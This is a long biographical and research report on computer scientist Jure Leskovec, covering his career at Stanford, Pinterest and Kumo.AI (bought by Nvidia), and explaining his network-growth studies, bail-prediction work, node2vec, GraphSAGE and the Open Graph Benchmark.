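# Jure Leskovec: career and work in network science and graph machine learning

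## Education, posts and honours

Jure Leskovec, born in Slovenia in 1980, is a computer scientist who studies networks and builds machine learning methods for them. He has taught at Stanford University since 2009 and is now a full professor. While at Stanford, he also served as chief scientist of Pinterest and co-founded two companies, Kosei and Kumo.AI. Nvidia bought Kumo in 2026, and Leskovec now works for both Nvidia and Stanford.

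A network, or graph, consists of items, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. On a social network, each member is a node and each friendship is an edge. In a shop's records, customers and products can both be nodes, with each purchase an edge from a customer to a product. Graph machine learning methods learn from these connections to predict something about a node (whether a customer will leave), an edge (whether two people will become friends) or a whole graph (whether a molecule is toxic). An ordinary prediction model uses each customer's own record, while a graph method also uses the products the customer bought and the other people who bought them. This helps most when the customer's own record contains little information. On his homepage, *Jure Leskovec*, Leskovec describes his field as applied machine learning for large interconnected systems, with examples ranging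 from proteins in a cell to people in a society.

### Ljubljana, Carnegie Mellon and Cornell

Leskovec's way into research began before university. He started school in Šentjošt nad Horjulom, a village near Ljubljana, in a class of five pupils. He won the national computing competition in the eighth grade and went on to the mathematics class of Gimnazija Bežigrad, a secondary school in the capital. A classmate's father worked at the Jožef Stefan Institute, a Ljubljana research institute that was looking for young talent, and Leskovec put himself forward. Marko Grobelnik and Darko Zupanič took him into its artificial intelligence department. He recounts this in a 2013 interview that makes up much of *Fenomen Jureta Leskovca* (2026), a profile in the newspaper Gorenjski glas. While at secondary school he won national competitions twice more, and the prize was two months of summer work in the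 United States.

He stayed at the institute while he studied computer science at the University of Ljubljana. He still has a 20 per cent post in the same department, according to COBISS's *dr. Jurij Leskovec*, his entry in Slovenia's register of researchers. Jurij is the formal version of his first name, and Stanford's personnel lists sometimes use it too. The entry lists his fields as intelligent systems and sociology.

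Leskovec received his first degree in 2004. The title of his diploma defence translates as "learning to summarise texts by conversion into a semantic network". A semantic network is a graph of what a text is about. *Extracting Summary Sentences Based on the Document Semantic Graph* (Leskovec, Milic-Frayling and Grobelnik, 2005), a Microsoft Research report, describes a method built on the same idea. The program analyses the grammar of each sentence and reduces it to triples of subject, predicate and object. A sentence about a council passing its budget would yield something like "council, passes, budget". The triples from all the sentences form a graph of the document. The program then builds a second graph in the same way from a summary that a person has made by picking sentences out of that document.

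Each triple in the document's graph either appears in the human summary's graph or doesn't, which gives the program labelled examples to learn from. The three researchers trained a support vector machine, a learning algorithm that looks for the boundary that best separates two classes of example, to pick out the triples that belong in a summary. In a new document, the classifier marks the triples worth keeping, and these identify the sentences to extract. The method turns a text into a network and then learns from its parts, and Kumo would later do much the same with company databases.

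Leskovec moved from Ljubljana to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where Christos Faloutsos supervised his doctorate. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Jure Leskovec (SCS 2007, 2008)*, he earned a master's in knowledge discovery and data mining and a PhD in machine learning; the years in the title fit the master's and the PhD, respectively. He proposed his thesis in May 2007 as "Dynamics of Real-world Networks" and completed it in September 2008 as *Dynamics of Large Networks*. On the thesis page, Leskovec (2008) listed seven papers from 2005 to 2007 as the work behind it. They cover how networks grow, how to generate realistic artificial networks, and how recommendations and blog posts spread from person to person.

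Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell University, co-wrote three of those seven papers. Leskovec had been publishing with Kleinberg since 2005, and in 2008 he went to Cornell for a postdoctoral year under him.

### Stanford

Leskovec joined Stanford's computer science department as an assistant professor in September 2009 (Stanford Data Science, *Jure Leskovec*). He received tenure with his promotion to associate professor "without limit of time", effective 1 August 2016 (Stanford University, *Report of the President*, 2016).

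Stanford University's *Faculty Milestone Celebration* dates Leskovec's promotion to full professor to 1 April 2023. This report uses that date because the university confers the rank. A 2021 conference biography supports it, as it still lists him as an associate professor. Horus' *Dr. Jure Leskovec*, a Slovenian award text from 2016, lists him as *redni profesor* (full professor) from that year, but Horus most likely mistook his 2016 tenure decision for a promotion to that rank. Stanford HAI's *Jure Leskovec*, a page of the university's institute for human-centred AI, is three years out of date and still lists him as an associate professor.

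At Stanford, he belongs to the AI Lab, the Machine Learning Group and the Center for Research on Foundation Models, which studies models that developers train once on broad data and then apply to many tasks. His doctoral students include Himabindu Lakkaraju and Emma Pierson. His research group is also known for its free resources, including the SNAP collection of network data and software and the PyG programming library.

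His best-known course is Machine Learning with Graphs, which Stanford students take in person and anyone can watch on YouTube. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the recordings have more than 2 million views, and the course is among the most popular machine learning courses on YouTube. Views are a rough measure of teaching, since one person may account for dozens and many viewers stop after a few minutes, but 2 million is still far more than a specialised graduate course could reach in a lecture hall.

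### Pinterest and the Biohub

Leskovec co-founded Kosei, a start-up for machine learning on large datasets, in 2014. Pinterest bought it in January 2015, and he became Pinterest's chief scientist. The exact dates he held that job are less clear. Horus lists him in the post in 2016, as does *Jure Leskovec*, a 2021 biography from IW3C2, the committee behind the Web Conference. Stanford University's current profile describes it as a past job.

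Leskovec joined Stanford in 2009, more than five years before Pinterest bought his company. The two jobs then overlapped for years, and the 2021 biography lists him in both posts. Carnegie Mellon's award page wrongly places the Pinterest job "prior to Stanford". The overlap matters because the recommendation research he published from Stanford in that period had the backing of a company with live users.

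In the same years he held a third position, as an investigator at the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a biomedical research organisation funded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg. His task was to develop new methods for analysing biomedical data. He was still there in 2021 but later left, and Stanford's current profile lists the Biohub, like Pinterest, among his former posts. A Stanford Data Science page lists the Biohub post as current, but it also calls him an associate professor, so it dates from before April 2023.

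### Kumo and its sale to Nvidia

Leskovec was chief scientist of Kumo.AI, which sold software that uses a company's own records to make predictions, such as which customers are about to cancel. The chief executive was Vanja Josifovski, who had been chief technology officer of Airbnb and held a senior post at Pinterest. Hema Raghavan, who had led AI work at LinkedIn, ran engineering. The company's office was in Mountain View, a few kilometres from the Stanford campus.

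Kumo AI had about fifty people in the spring of 2025. Goldman (2026), in *Nvidia snaps up Kumo AI in latest acquisition*, reported in Fortune that it had raised $37 million in two rounds in 2022 from investors including Sequoia Capital, and that its customers included Reddit, the delivery company DoorDash and the British grocer Sainsbury's. Vrbanus (2026), in *Nvidia preuzela startup slovenskog osnivača za više od 400 milijuna dolara*, adds that it was valued at $250 million at the time of those rounds.

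The year Kumo was founded is uncertain. Goldman writes that Leskovec co-founded it in 2022 and calls it a four-year-old company, but according to an editorial in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, quoted in Gorenjski glas, it has been in business since 2021. Neither source cites a registration document. Both dates make sense if the founders started work in 2021 and first raised outside money in 2022. A company that closes two funding rounds in a single year has usually existed for some time before the first, so 2021 is the better date for the start, though this is an inference.

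At the beginning of June 2026, an Nvidia partnerships manager welcomed the Kumo team on LinkedIn, but later deleted the post. On 3 June Goldman reported that Nvidia had bought Kumo, citing two people familiar with the deal, who also told her that the three founders had moved to Nvidia in May. Nvidia declined to comment, and Kumo's website did not mention a new owner. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia snaps up Kumo AI, a predictive AI startup* (2026), drawing on Fortune and the technology publication The Information, described the deal as already final.

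Nvidia has never announced a price, and Goldman could not learn the terms. The figure in most later coverage goes back to The Information. According to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, in *27亿，黄仁勋买下AI公司* (2026), that report relied on one unnamed person with knowledge of the matter, who put the price at "at least" $400 million. Other outlets repeated this estimate in different forms. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $400 Million for AI Software Firm Kumo* gives it as a plain sum in the headline, Vrbanus gives an alleged price above $400 million, and Gorenjski glas gives a round $400 million in its own text. The Delo passage gives about 400 million euros, which is probably a slip, since the original report was in dollars.

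If the estimate is right, Nvidia paid at least 1.6 times the 2022 valuation and nearly eleven times what investors had put in. Vrbanus counts the sale as Leskovec's second exit in the millions, which implies that Kosei also sold for millions.

Nvidia's reasons for wanting Kumo can only be guessed at. PYMNTS repeats two suggestions from the original report. Nvidia could add Kumo's models to AI Foundry, its service for companies that want custom models, or it could have Kumo's researchers build new models for business data. The second would make Kumo's people at least as valuable as its product. The founders' move in May, before the deal was public, is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

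Goldman and SiliconANGLE both cite LinkedIn profiles that identify the founders, including Leskovec, as Nvidia employees, but neither gives his title there. He also remains at Stanford. Delo wrote in June 2026 that he works for both the university and Nvidia, and his homepage still lists him as Professor of Computer Science and invites undergraduates, graduate students and postdocs to apply to his group. It is unclear how he divides his time between the two.

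### Honours

Leskovec won his first awards for his early research. An old instructor biography on Coursera, the online course platform, lists best paper awards from four data mining and web conferences (KDD, WSDM, ICDM and WWW) and the ACM KDD dissertation award for the best doctoral thesis in data mining. The biography gives no years, but it calls him an assistant professor, so he had won all of them before August 2016. The dissertation award must be later than his thesis of September 2008.

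Most of the later honours have firm dates. Stanford's profile lists those from 2011 to 2019, and *Jure Leskovec*, a speaker biography from The AI Conference, adds the one from 2023.

| Year | Honour | What it recognises |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Microsoft Research Faculty Fellowship | Promising academics early in their careers |
| 2012 | Okawa Research Award | Research in information and telecommunications |
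| 2012 | Alfred P. Sloan Fellowship | Outstanding early-career researchers |
| 2015 | Lagrange Prize, with Panos Ipeirotis | Research on complex systems |
| 2019 | ICDM Research Contributions Award | Contributions to data mining research |
| 2023 | ACM SIGKDD Innovation Award | Technical innovation in data mining with lasting influence |
| 2025 | Carnegie Mellon Alumni Achievement Award | His work in data science, machine learning and network science |

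The University of Antwerp has also given him an honorary doctorate. Carnegie Mellon lists it without a year in its 2025 citation, so he received it in 2025 or earlier. In March 2026 Stanford's provost held a celebration for 202 faculty members who had recently gained tenure or a full professorship, including Leskovec, who was honoured for his 2023 promotion.

Leskovec received the 2011 and 2012 fellowships for his promise as a young academic. The two data mining awards, of 2019 and 2023, are stronger evidence about the research itself, because specialists in his field gave them after years of results. Stanford University also credits his work with twelve best paper awards and five "test of time" awards. The test of time awards are similarly strong evidence, because conferences give them about ten years after a paper appears, when it is clear whether others have used it.

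Biographies of Leskovec deserve more caution. Stanford and The AI Conference both describe him as a pioneer of graph neural networks, in almost identical sentences, and Carnegie Mellon makes a similar claim for graph machine learning as a whole. The matching sentences probably share a source, quite possibly Leskovec's own publicity material, and should not count as independent judgements. The two biographies also differ on the PyG library, which Stanford says he "co-authored" and the conference says he "created".

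Citation counts vary just as much with the source. Carnegie Mellon credits his work with more than 200,000 citations. COBISS lists 50,014 in Scopus and 25,383 in Web of Science, two commercial indexes of scholarly literature, but it counts only the publications it has linked to each index (122 and 93, respectively). He is very widely cited by any of these counts, but his total can be compared with another scientist's only if both come from the same index.

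## Observational studies of large networks

Leskovec's first major results came from observational studies, in which researchers analyse existing records of people's behaviour rather than assigning treatments. These records, such as a messaging company's logs or a court's case files, were created to run a service or process cases, not for research. They can cover far more people than any experiment, which makes them good for describing patterns. They are much worse for explaining those patterns, because people who differ in one respect usually differ in others too. The records may also omit the cases needed to answer a question, as happens in several of the studies below.

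### How networks grow

In the early 2000s, most models of growing networks assumed that the average number of links per node stays constant and that the distance between nodes (the number of links on the shortest path between them) slowly increases. Researchers had mostly studied single snapshots of networks, which can't show a trend. In *Graph Evolution*, Leskovec, Kleinberg and Faloutsos (2008) tested both assumptions on networks with dated records and found that both were wrong. They had first reported this in 2005 and published this longer study in a journal in 2007; the online copy is dated 2008.

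They had twelve datasets from seven sources. Because they knew when each node had joined, they could rebuild a network as it stood in any month or year and count its nodes and edges. On logarithmic scales, the counts for each network fell close to a straight line, which means that the number of edges E grows as a power of the number of nodes N:

E = c·N^a

Here c is a constant and a is the slope of the line. If a is 1, the average number of links per node stays the same as the network grows. If a is 2, each node links, on average, to a fixed share of the others. All twelve networks had values of a between 1 and 2, a pattern that the three researchers called densification.

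Suppose that a is 1.5 and a network has 1,000 nodes and 5,000 edges. Each edge has two ends, so the average node has 10 links. When the network grows to 10,000 nodes, the number of edges grows by a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32, to roughly 158,000. The average node then has about 32 links, 3.2 times as many as before.

The measured exponents varied widely. The last column below applies the same arithmetic to each.

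| Network | Nodes at the end | Period | Exponent a | Links per node after tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, theoretical high energy physics | 29,555 | 124 months | 1.68 | × 4.8 |
| Citations, US patents | 3.9 million | 37 years | 1.66 | × 4.6 |
| Citations, a second area of high energy physics | 30,501 | 124 months | 1.56 | × 3.6 |
| Product recommendations between shoppers | 3.9 million | 710 days | 1.26 | × 1.8 |
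| Connections between parts of the Internet | 6,474 | 785 days | 1.18 | × 1.5 |
| Email at a research institution | 35,756 | 18 months | 1.12 | × 1.3 |
| Actors and their films | 1.2 million | 114 years | 1.11 | × 1.3 |
| Physicists and their papers (five networks) | 19,309 to 62,085 | 10 years | 1.08 to 1.15 | × 1.2 to 1.4 |

Densification is dramatic only in the citation networks, where it means that reference lists get longer. The other networks also densify, but modestly. Seven of the twelve networks come from one online archive of physics papers, so the twelve are not all independent confirmations. Better support comes from another researcher, Katz, who independently found the same law in citation networks, as Leskovec and colleagues acknowledge.

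The finding about distances was more surprising. The three researchers measured each network's effective diameter, the distance within which 90 per cent of all connected pairs of nodes lie. A single stray chain of nodes affects this measure less than it affects the longest distance. They had expected the effective diameter to rise slowly as the networks grew, but it fell. In a citation network, a paper's references are fixed when it is published, so two old papers can only get closer if a later paper links their fields by citing both.

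Missing early data could produce both effects. The first papers in a citation dataset mostly cite work from before the dataset begins, which isn't in the graph. More of the work cited by later papers is in the graph, so links per node would rise even if reference lists stayed the same length. Distances could also shrink because the early graph lacked links to older papers.

To test this, the researchers threw away some of the past that they did have. The physics citations began in 1993, for example, and they pretended that collection had started in 1995. For patents they moved the start from 1975 to 1985. They then compared three curves:

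- the effective diameter of the full network;
- the distances among nodes from after the new start date, with older nodes still available as shortcuts;
- the same distances after deleting every link that the older nodes had made.

If missing data had caused the shrinking, the third curve should have behaved differently from the other two. For the physics citations, all three stayed close together. For the patents and the network of physicists and papers, the curves differed at the cut-off but soon converged, and the diameter kept falling. The Internet data had no missing past, and its diameter also fell. The objection doesn't apply to the rise in citations per patent either, because the patent records include each patent's complete citation list.

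Densification could also be an artefact of most of these graphs never losing nodes or links. Two people who emailed each other once stay linked, so links accumulate. The researchers rebuilt the email network from only the latest two months of messages at each point, and the exponent rose from 1.12 to 1.21. The Internet network, which does lose nodes and links, also densified. This check doesn't fix another weakness of the email data, which is complete only for 1,258 addresses at the institution itself. For everyone else, it covers only their mail with those addresses.

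It is harder to explain why networks grow this way. One model in *Graph Evolution* sorts nodes into communities within communities. Each community contains b smaller ones, and a link becomes c times less likely with each level it crosses. When c is between 1 and b, the exponent is a = 2 − log_b(c), so b = 4 and c = 2 give 1.5, as in the example above. Networks in this model densify, but their diameter slowly grows.

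The "forest fire" model produces both effects. A new node links to a random existing node, follows some of that node's links, connects to the nodes it finds there, and repeats the process until it dies out. An author who finds one relevant paper and follows its references does much the same. Occasionally the process spreads far, and the new node connects distant parts of the network. In simulations, two parameters were enough to produce densification, shrinking distances, and the usual pattern of a few nodes with many links and many nodes with few. A simple local rule could therefore explain the pattern, but other rules might too, and growth records alone aren't enough to determine which one real authors or shoppers follow.

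### Messages and news

As an intern at Microsoft Research, Leskovec worked with Eric Horvitz on the logs of Microsoft's instant-messaging service for June 2006, without access to the text of messages. In *Planetary-Scale Views on an Instant-Messaging Network* (Leskovec and Horvitz, 2008), they counted 240 million people who logged in that month, of whom 180 million took part in a conversation. These users held 30 billion conversations, about 1 billion a day, and sent around 7 billion messages a day, which would come to some 200 billion for the month.

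The two researchers linked any two people who had exchanged at least one message, which gave 1.3 billion links. They then measured the distance from 1,000 randomly chosen people to everyone else, and the average was 6.6 links. Their introduction gives the median as 6 and a later section gives it as 7. The later figure must be right, because only 48 per cent of people were within six links.

Leskovec and Horvitz present the average distance of 6.6 in the Messenger graph as confirmation of "six degrees of separation", the popular name for a result by Travers and Milgram. In that experiment, people passed letters from acquaintance to acquaintance, and 64 letters travelled from Nebraska to Boston in an average of 6.2 steps. The two averages measure different things, because people forwarding a letter have to guess at a good route, while a computer with the whole graph finds the shortest one.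 The Messenger graph also omits friendships that people kept up only by phone or in person that month, so true distances were probably shorter than 6.6.

The study also compared people who talked to each other with pairs chosen at random. Those who talked had the same language 80 per cent of the time, against 3 per cent for random pairs, and they were more likely to share a country and an age. Gender was the exception, as 54 per cent of links joined a man and a woman, slightly more than the 49 per cent expected by chance. These findings rely on what users typed into their profiles. They also can't separate a preference for similar people from the fact that people mostly meet others who live nearby and speak their language.

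During his Cornell year, Leskovec worked with Kleinberg and Lars Backstrom on how news spreads. They tracked short quoted phrases through 90 million articles from 1.6 million news sites and blogs over three months. Because people shorten and misquote phrases, the program first grouped variants of the same phrase by matching their wording and splitting a graph of similar phrases into clusters. In the abstract of a 2010 talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Leskovec reported that attention to a phrase typically peaked in blogs 2.5 hours after it peaked in the news media.

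The lag depends on what counts as news media. The researchers counted every site listed by Google News, about 20,000 in all, as news media and everything else as a blog. Kleinberg told Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, that this measure was imprecise but that they had to draw a line somewhere. The 2.5-hour lag doesn't support the conclusion that news starts in the traditional media and then moves to blogs, because the timing of a peak reveals little about who mentioned a phrase first. The writer Scott Rosenberg, quoted in the same article, expected people to draw that conclusion. The researchers separately looked for phrases that caught on in blogs well before their overall peak, and found that 3.5 per cent of phrases moved from blogs to the media in this way. This is better evidence than the lag for a mostly one-way flow from the media to blogs, although it relies on the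 same division of sites.

A later version of the method from Stanford worked at a larger scale. It processed 6.1 billion posts and articles, gathered over four years, in under five days on a single machine.

### Bail decisions

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and two co-authors, examined whether an algorithm could make better bail decisions than judges. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or to jail until the case is over. That decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. The researchers trained an algorithm to make this prediction from past cases.

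It is hard to check whether the algorithm does better, because the files show whether defendants committed a crime after release only for those the judges released. If the algorithm would free someone whom a judge jailed, nobody knows what that person would have done, so nobody can tell from the files which decision was right. Jailed defendants might also have behaved differently from released ones with the same record, since the judge may have noticed something in court that isn't in the file.

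The researchers partly solved this problem by using differences between judges. Some judges are more lenient than others, and courts assign cases to them almost at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict one 80. The algorithm then selects 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, those with the highest predicted risk. The remaining 80 were all actually released, so their outcomes are on record and nobody has to guess how a jailed defendant would have behaved. If these 80 committed fewer crimes than the 80 the strict judge released, the algorithm was better than the strict judge at choosing whom else to jail.

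This comparison can test jailing more people than a lenient judge does, but not freeing people whom even the lenient judges jailed. Evaluating a policy that frees them requires estimating how they would behave, based on released defendants who look similar in the recorded data.

In one policy simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime. A court couldn't have both gains in full, because they come from the same better predictions. A judge might also care about things other than total crime, particularly violence or racial inequity, and might look worse than the algorithm only for that reason. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked violence and racial inequity separately. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the gains were possible while reducing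 racial disparities.

The larger cut in jailing is the less certain figure, because it depends more on releasing people whose behaviour nobody observed. Both figures are also calculated as if the algorithm made the decision. In practice, a judge would usually see a score or a recommendation and could ignore it.

Later research supports the claim that judges predict badly. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes about defendants' risk, Courthouse News reported.

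Evidence from judges who use such tools is less encouraging. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, examined the use of real risk scores in sentencing for serious crimes. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, who are at high risk of reoffending, and over time they seemed to use the scores less. The study covered sentencing rather than bail, so it doesn't refute the 2018 result, but it shows how a predicted gain can disappear when judges use the scores in practice.

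Recommendations can also change decisions for reasons other than accuracy. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50 per cent. Albright attributes this to judges facing less blame if someone they release on an algorithm's advice then commits a violent crime. The 2018 study provides good evidence that courts could predict risk better than they do, but how much crime or jailing this would prevent in a working court is still unknown.

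### Movement during the COVID-19 pandemic

Leskovec's COVID-19 model also combined records of people's movements, sold by the company SafeGraph, with a simulation. The simulation was an SEIR model, a standard tool in epidemiology that moves people through four states: susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered. With the movement data, the researchers could estimate how different ways of reopening would affect infections and how infection rates would differ between areas with different populations.

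According to *What's next*, an article on using disease models to study health disparities, people in lower-income areas reduced their movements less, and a larger share of them caught the virus at particular places because those places were more crowded. The first result comes from the movement records. The second depends on the researchers' assumption that crowding speeds up transmission, which meant that a group visiting crowded places was bound to have more infections in the simulation. The model offers a plausible explanation for the higher infection rates of poorer people, but testing it would require evidence on where people actually caught the virus.

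Movement data may also represent some groups better than others. Erfani and Frias-Martinez (2023) suspected that this makes predictions less accurate for certain groups, and tested the idea on two county-level models in *A fairness assessment of mobility-based COVID-19 case prediction models*. The concern is especially relevant when a model's main finding is a difference between groups.

### SNAP

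Analyzing networks of this size requires special software, and Leskovec's group has released its own. *SNAP* (Leskovec and Sosič, 2016) describes the Stanford Network Analysis Platform, an open-source library for C++ and Python. It contains more than 140 algorithms, some for measuring a network's structure and others for generating artificial networks to compare with real ones. Programs can add or remove nodes and edges as they run, which matters for studying how networks grow.

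SNAP runs on a single machine with a large memory. If every person in the Messenger graph has a four-byte number and each edge is stored at both ends, the 1.3 billion edges take up about 11 gigabytes, well within the memory of one server. Keeping the graph on one machine also avoids sending data between machines each time an algorithm follows an edge.

The name also covers a public collection of network datasets. Leskovec and Sosič report that others use it widely to develop graph algorithms and compare their performance. A researcher with a faster way of finding communities, for instance, can test it on the same networks as everyone else. But two teams' results on the same network may still not be comparable if they choose different tasks or scoring methods. Leskovec and others later standardized the tasks and scoring as well, in the Open Graph Benchmark.

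## Methods and benchmarks for learning on graphs

Public datasets also helped researchers move from describing networks to making predictions about them. Leskovec's two best-known prediction methods are node2vec (2016) and GraphSAGE (2017), which researchers now use as baselines for newer methods.

Both methods produce embeddings, which are rows of numbers that a program learns for each node, so that similar nodes get similar rows. An ordinary prediction program takes a row of numbers for each item as input, so a node's place in a graph has to be converted into that form. Researchers used to design the numbers by hand, for instance by counting a node's links or the triangles around it, and often had to start again for each new task.

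Two people in a network can be similar because they are close together, as members of the same circle of friends are, or because they play the same role, such as connecting the members of their own separate circles. People with the same role may be far apart in the network, so an embedding that captures one kind of similarity may miss the other.

### node2vec

Grover and Leskovec (2016) designed *node2vec* to capture both. They started from a language method that learns a row of numbers for each word by predicting the words around it. To get the equivalent of sentences from a graph, a program can walk at random from node to node and record the nodes it visits. DeepWalk, by Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena (2014), already did this, with an equal chance of moving to each neighbour. Grover and Leskovec added a bias to the walk.

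Suppose the walk has just moved from node t to node v. The program gives each neighbour of v a weight:

- 1/p for t itself, which means going back;
- 1 for a node that also has a link to t;
- 1/q for a node with no link to t, which means moving away.

The probability of each step is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. With p = 4, q = 0.5 and one neighbour of each kind, the weights are 0.25, 1 and 2, which add up to 3.25. The probabilities are about 0.08 for going back, 0.31 for moving to the shared neighbour and 0.62 for moving away. If p and q are both 1, each step has a probability of one third, and the method is the same as DeepWalk.

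A low q sends walks outwards and a high q keeps them close to where they started. Grover and Leskovec illustrated the difference on a network that links 77 characters from *Les Misérables* when they appear together. With q = 0.5, the embeddings grouped characters from the same subplot. With q = 2, they grouped characters with similar roles, such as those who connect different subplots.

To train the embeddings, the program looks at which nodes n appear near node u in the walks. It then adjusts the numbers to make those nodes more probable under this formula:

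Pr(n | u) = exp(f(n)·f(u)) / Σ exp(f(v)·f(u))

Here f(u) is the embedding of u, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and the sum runs over every node v in the graph. Nodes that often appear together end up with similar embeddings. Computing the full sum is too slow for a large graph, so the program compares each real neighbour with a few random nodes instead. In the experiments, each embedding had 128 numbers, and ten walks of length 80 started from every node.

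The first test was to predict the labels of half the nodes in a network from the labels of the other half. The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. LINE, another embedding method, uses only nodes one or two steps away.

| Network and labels | Nodes | LINE | DeepWalk | node2vec | Gain over DeepWalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloggers and their interests | 10,312 | 0.078 | 0.211 | 0.258 | 22.3% |
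| Human proteins and biological states | 3,890 | 0.145 | 0.177 | 0.179 | 1.3% |
| Words in Wikipedia and parts of speech | 4,777 | 0.116 | 0.127 | 0.155 | 21.8% |

The comparison somewhat favours node2vec. For each network, Grover and Leskovec used a tenth of the labels to choose the best of 25 combinations of p and q, one of which was DeepWalk itself, so node2vec was unlikely to do much worse than DeepWalk. The gains on the blogger and word networks are still large for two extra settings, but biasing the walks made almost no difference on the protein network.

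In a second test, they hid half of a network's edges and measured how well each method distinguished these from pairs of nodes with no link. Their headline gain of 12.6 per cent, on a network of astrophysicists who write papers together, is over a simple formula based on shared neighbours. On the same network, DeepWalk scored 0.934 and node2vec 0.937. The two tied on Facebook friendships and differed clearly only on proteins, where DeepWalk scored 0.744 and node2vec 0.772. Most of the benefit for predicting links came from using learned embeddings, which DeepWalk also did.

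The method produced embeddings for a million nodes in less than four hours, and the SNAP software includes a fast version. According to *SEGCECO*, a paper on communication between cells, later research found that node2vec, DeepWalk and LINE all implicitly factorise a matrix of the network. This links them to an older family of techniques that Grover and Leskovec had presented as a rival approach.

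node2vec's main weakness is with new nodes. In slides for a Stanford course, Leskovec and Ghashami (2023) describe this type of embedding as a lookup table with one column per node. A person who joins the network after training has no column.

### GraphSAGE

Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, solved this by learning a rule for computing embeddings instead of a table. Their method, GraphSAGE (from "sample and aggregate"), is a graph neural network. It starts from each node's own features, such as the words of a post, and updates them in rounds. In round k, node v goes through two steps:

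a_v^k = AGGREGATE({h_u^(k−1) for each u in N(v)})

h_v^k = σ(W^k · [h_v^(k−1), a_v^k])

N(v) is a random sample of v's neighbours, and h_u^(k−1) is neighbour u's list of numbers from the previous round. The first step combines the neighbours' lists into one, for instance by taking their mean. The second appends this combined list to v's own numbers, multiplies the result by a table of learned weights W, and applies σ, which turns negative numbers into zero. Finally, the program rescales the result to length 1.

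For example, a scientific paper whose abstract uses the word "cell" twice and "gene" once might have the features (2, 1). If it links to three other papers with features (3, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 2), their mean is (1, 2), and placing the two lists end to end gives (2, 1, 1, 2). With weights (1, 0, 1, 0) for the first output and (0, 2, 0, 1) for the second, the outputs are 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 × 1 + 2 = 4. Neither is negative, so σ changes nothing. Dividing (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives the embedding after one round, (0.6, 0.8). A second round would do the same with the neighbours' new numbers, which by then contain information from their own neighbours.

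The program can immediately apply the same weights to a paper published after training, because that paper also has words and references. DeepWalk and node2vec would have to make new walks and train further, which is why Hamilton and colleagues found DeepWalk 100 to 500 times slower at handling new nodes. An entirely new graph is even harder for these older methods. Their training depends only on how embeddings relate to one another, so rotating all of them together makes no difference. As a result, embeddings trained separately on two graphs can't be compared directly.

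Sampling limits the computation needed for each embedding. The experiments used two rounds with samples of 25 and 10 neighbours, so an embedding draws on at most 250 nodes two steps away, however many links a node has. A second round improved accuracy by about 10 to 15 per cent. Further rounds added at most 5 per cent and took 10 to 100 times as long.

GraphSAGE wasn't the first graph neural network. Gori, Monfardini and Scarselli had published one in 2005, and GraphSAGE is closely related to the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling. A GCN averages a node together with its neighbours, while GraphSAGE keeps the node's own numbers separate. Hamilton and colleagues also showed how to apply the approach to unseen nodes, and tested it in three settings:

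- 302,424 biology papers, where the task was to name the field of papers from 2005 after training on 2000 to 2004;
- 232,965 Reddit posts from September 2014, where the task was to name the community of posts from the last third of the month;
- protein networks from different human tissues, with 20 networks for training and two unseen ones for testing.

The scores are micro-F1, which also runs from 0 to 1 but gives common labels more weight. In the two "without labels" rows, the embeddings come from the graph and its features alone.

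| Method | Papers | Reddit | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features only, no graph | 0.575 | 0.585 | 0.422 |
| DeepWalk plus features, without labels | 0.701 | 0.691 | – |
| GraphSAGE (pooling), without labels | 0.798 | 0.892 | 0.502 |
| GraphSAGE (mean), with labels | 0.820 | 0.950 | 0.598 |
| GraphSAGE (pooling), with labels | 0.839 | 0.948 | 0.600 |

The pooling version passes each neighbour through a small neural network and keeps the highest value of each output across the neighbours. The fairest comparison is between the two rows without labels, where GraphSAGE leads DeepWalk by 14 per cent on papers and 29 per cent on Reddit. node2vec wasn't among the baselines. Chen and Zhu soon raised the protein scores by tuning GraphSAGE for that task and improving its training, an early sign of how much results in this field depend on tuning.

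### The Open Graph Benchmark

*Open Graph Benchmark* (Hu, Fey and colleagues, 2020), on which Leskovec was the last of eight authors, described problems with the usual tests of graph methods. The most popular networks for predicting labels had only 2,700 to 20,000 nodes, too few to show reliable differences between graph neural networks. In one of them, Cora, 42 per cent of the nodes leaked information about their labels through their features. Teams also split the data into training and test sets in different ways.

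Leskovec's earlier tests had some of these faults. In the GraphSAGE datasets, 83 per cent of the protein nodes and 65 per cent of the Reddit nodes were used for training, which left test sets that closely resembled the training data. By 2020, newer methods scored 99.5 and 97.0 out of 100 on them. In the node2vec study, the hidden edges that the method had to predict were chosen at random. A social network that recommends friends has a harder task, since it must predict future friendships from past ones.

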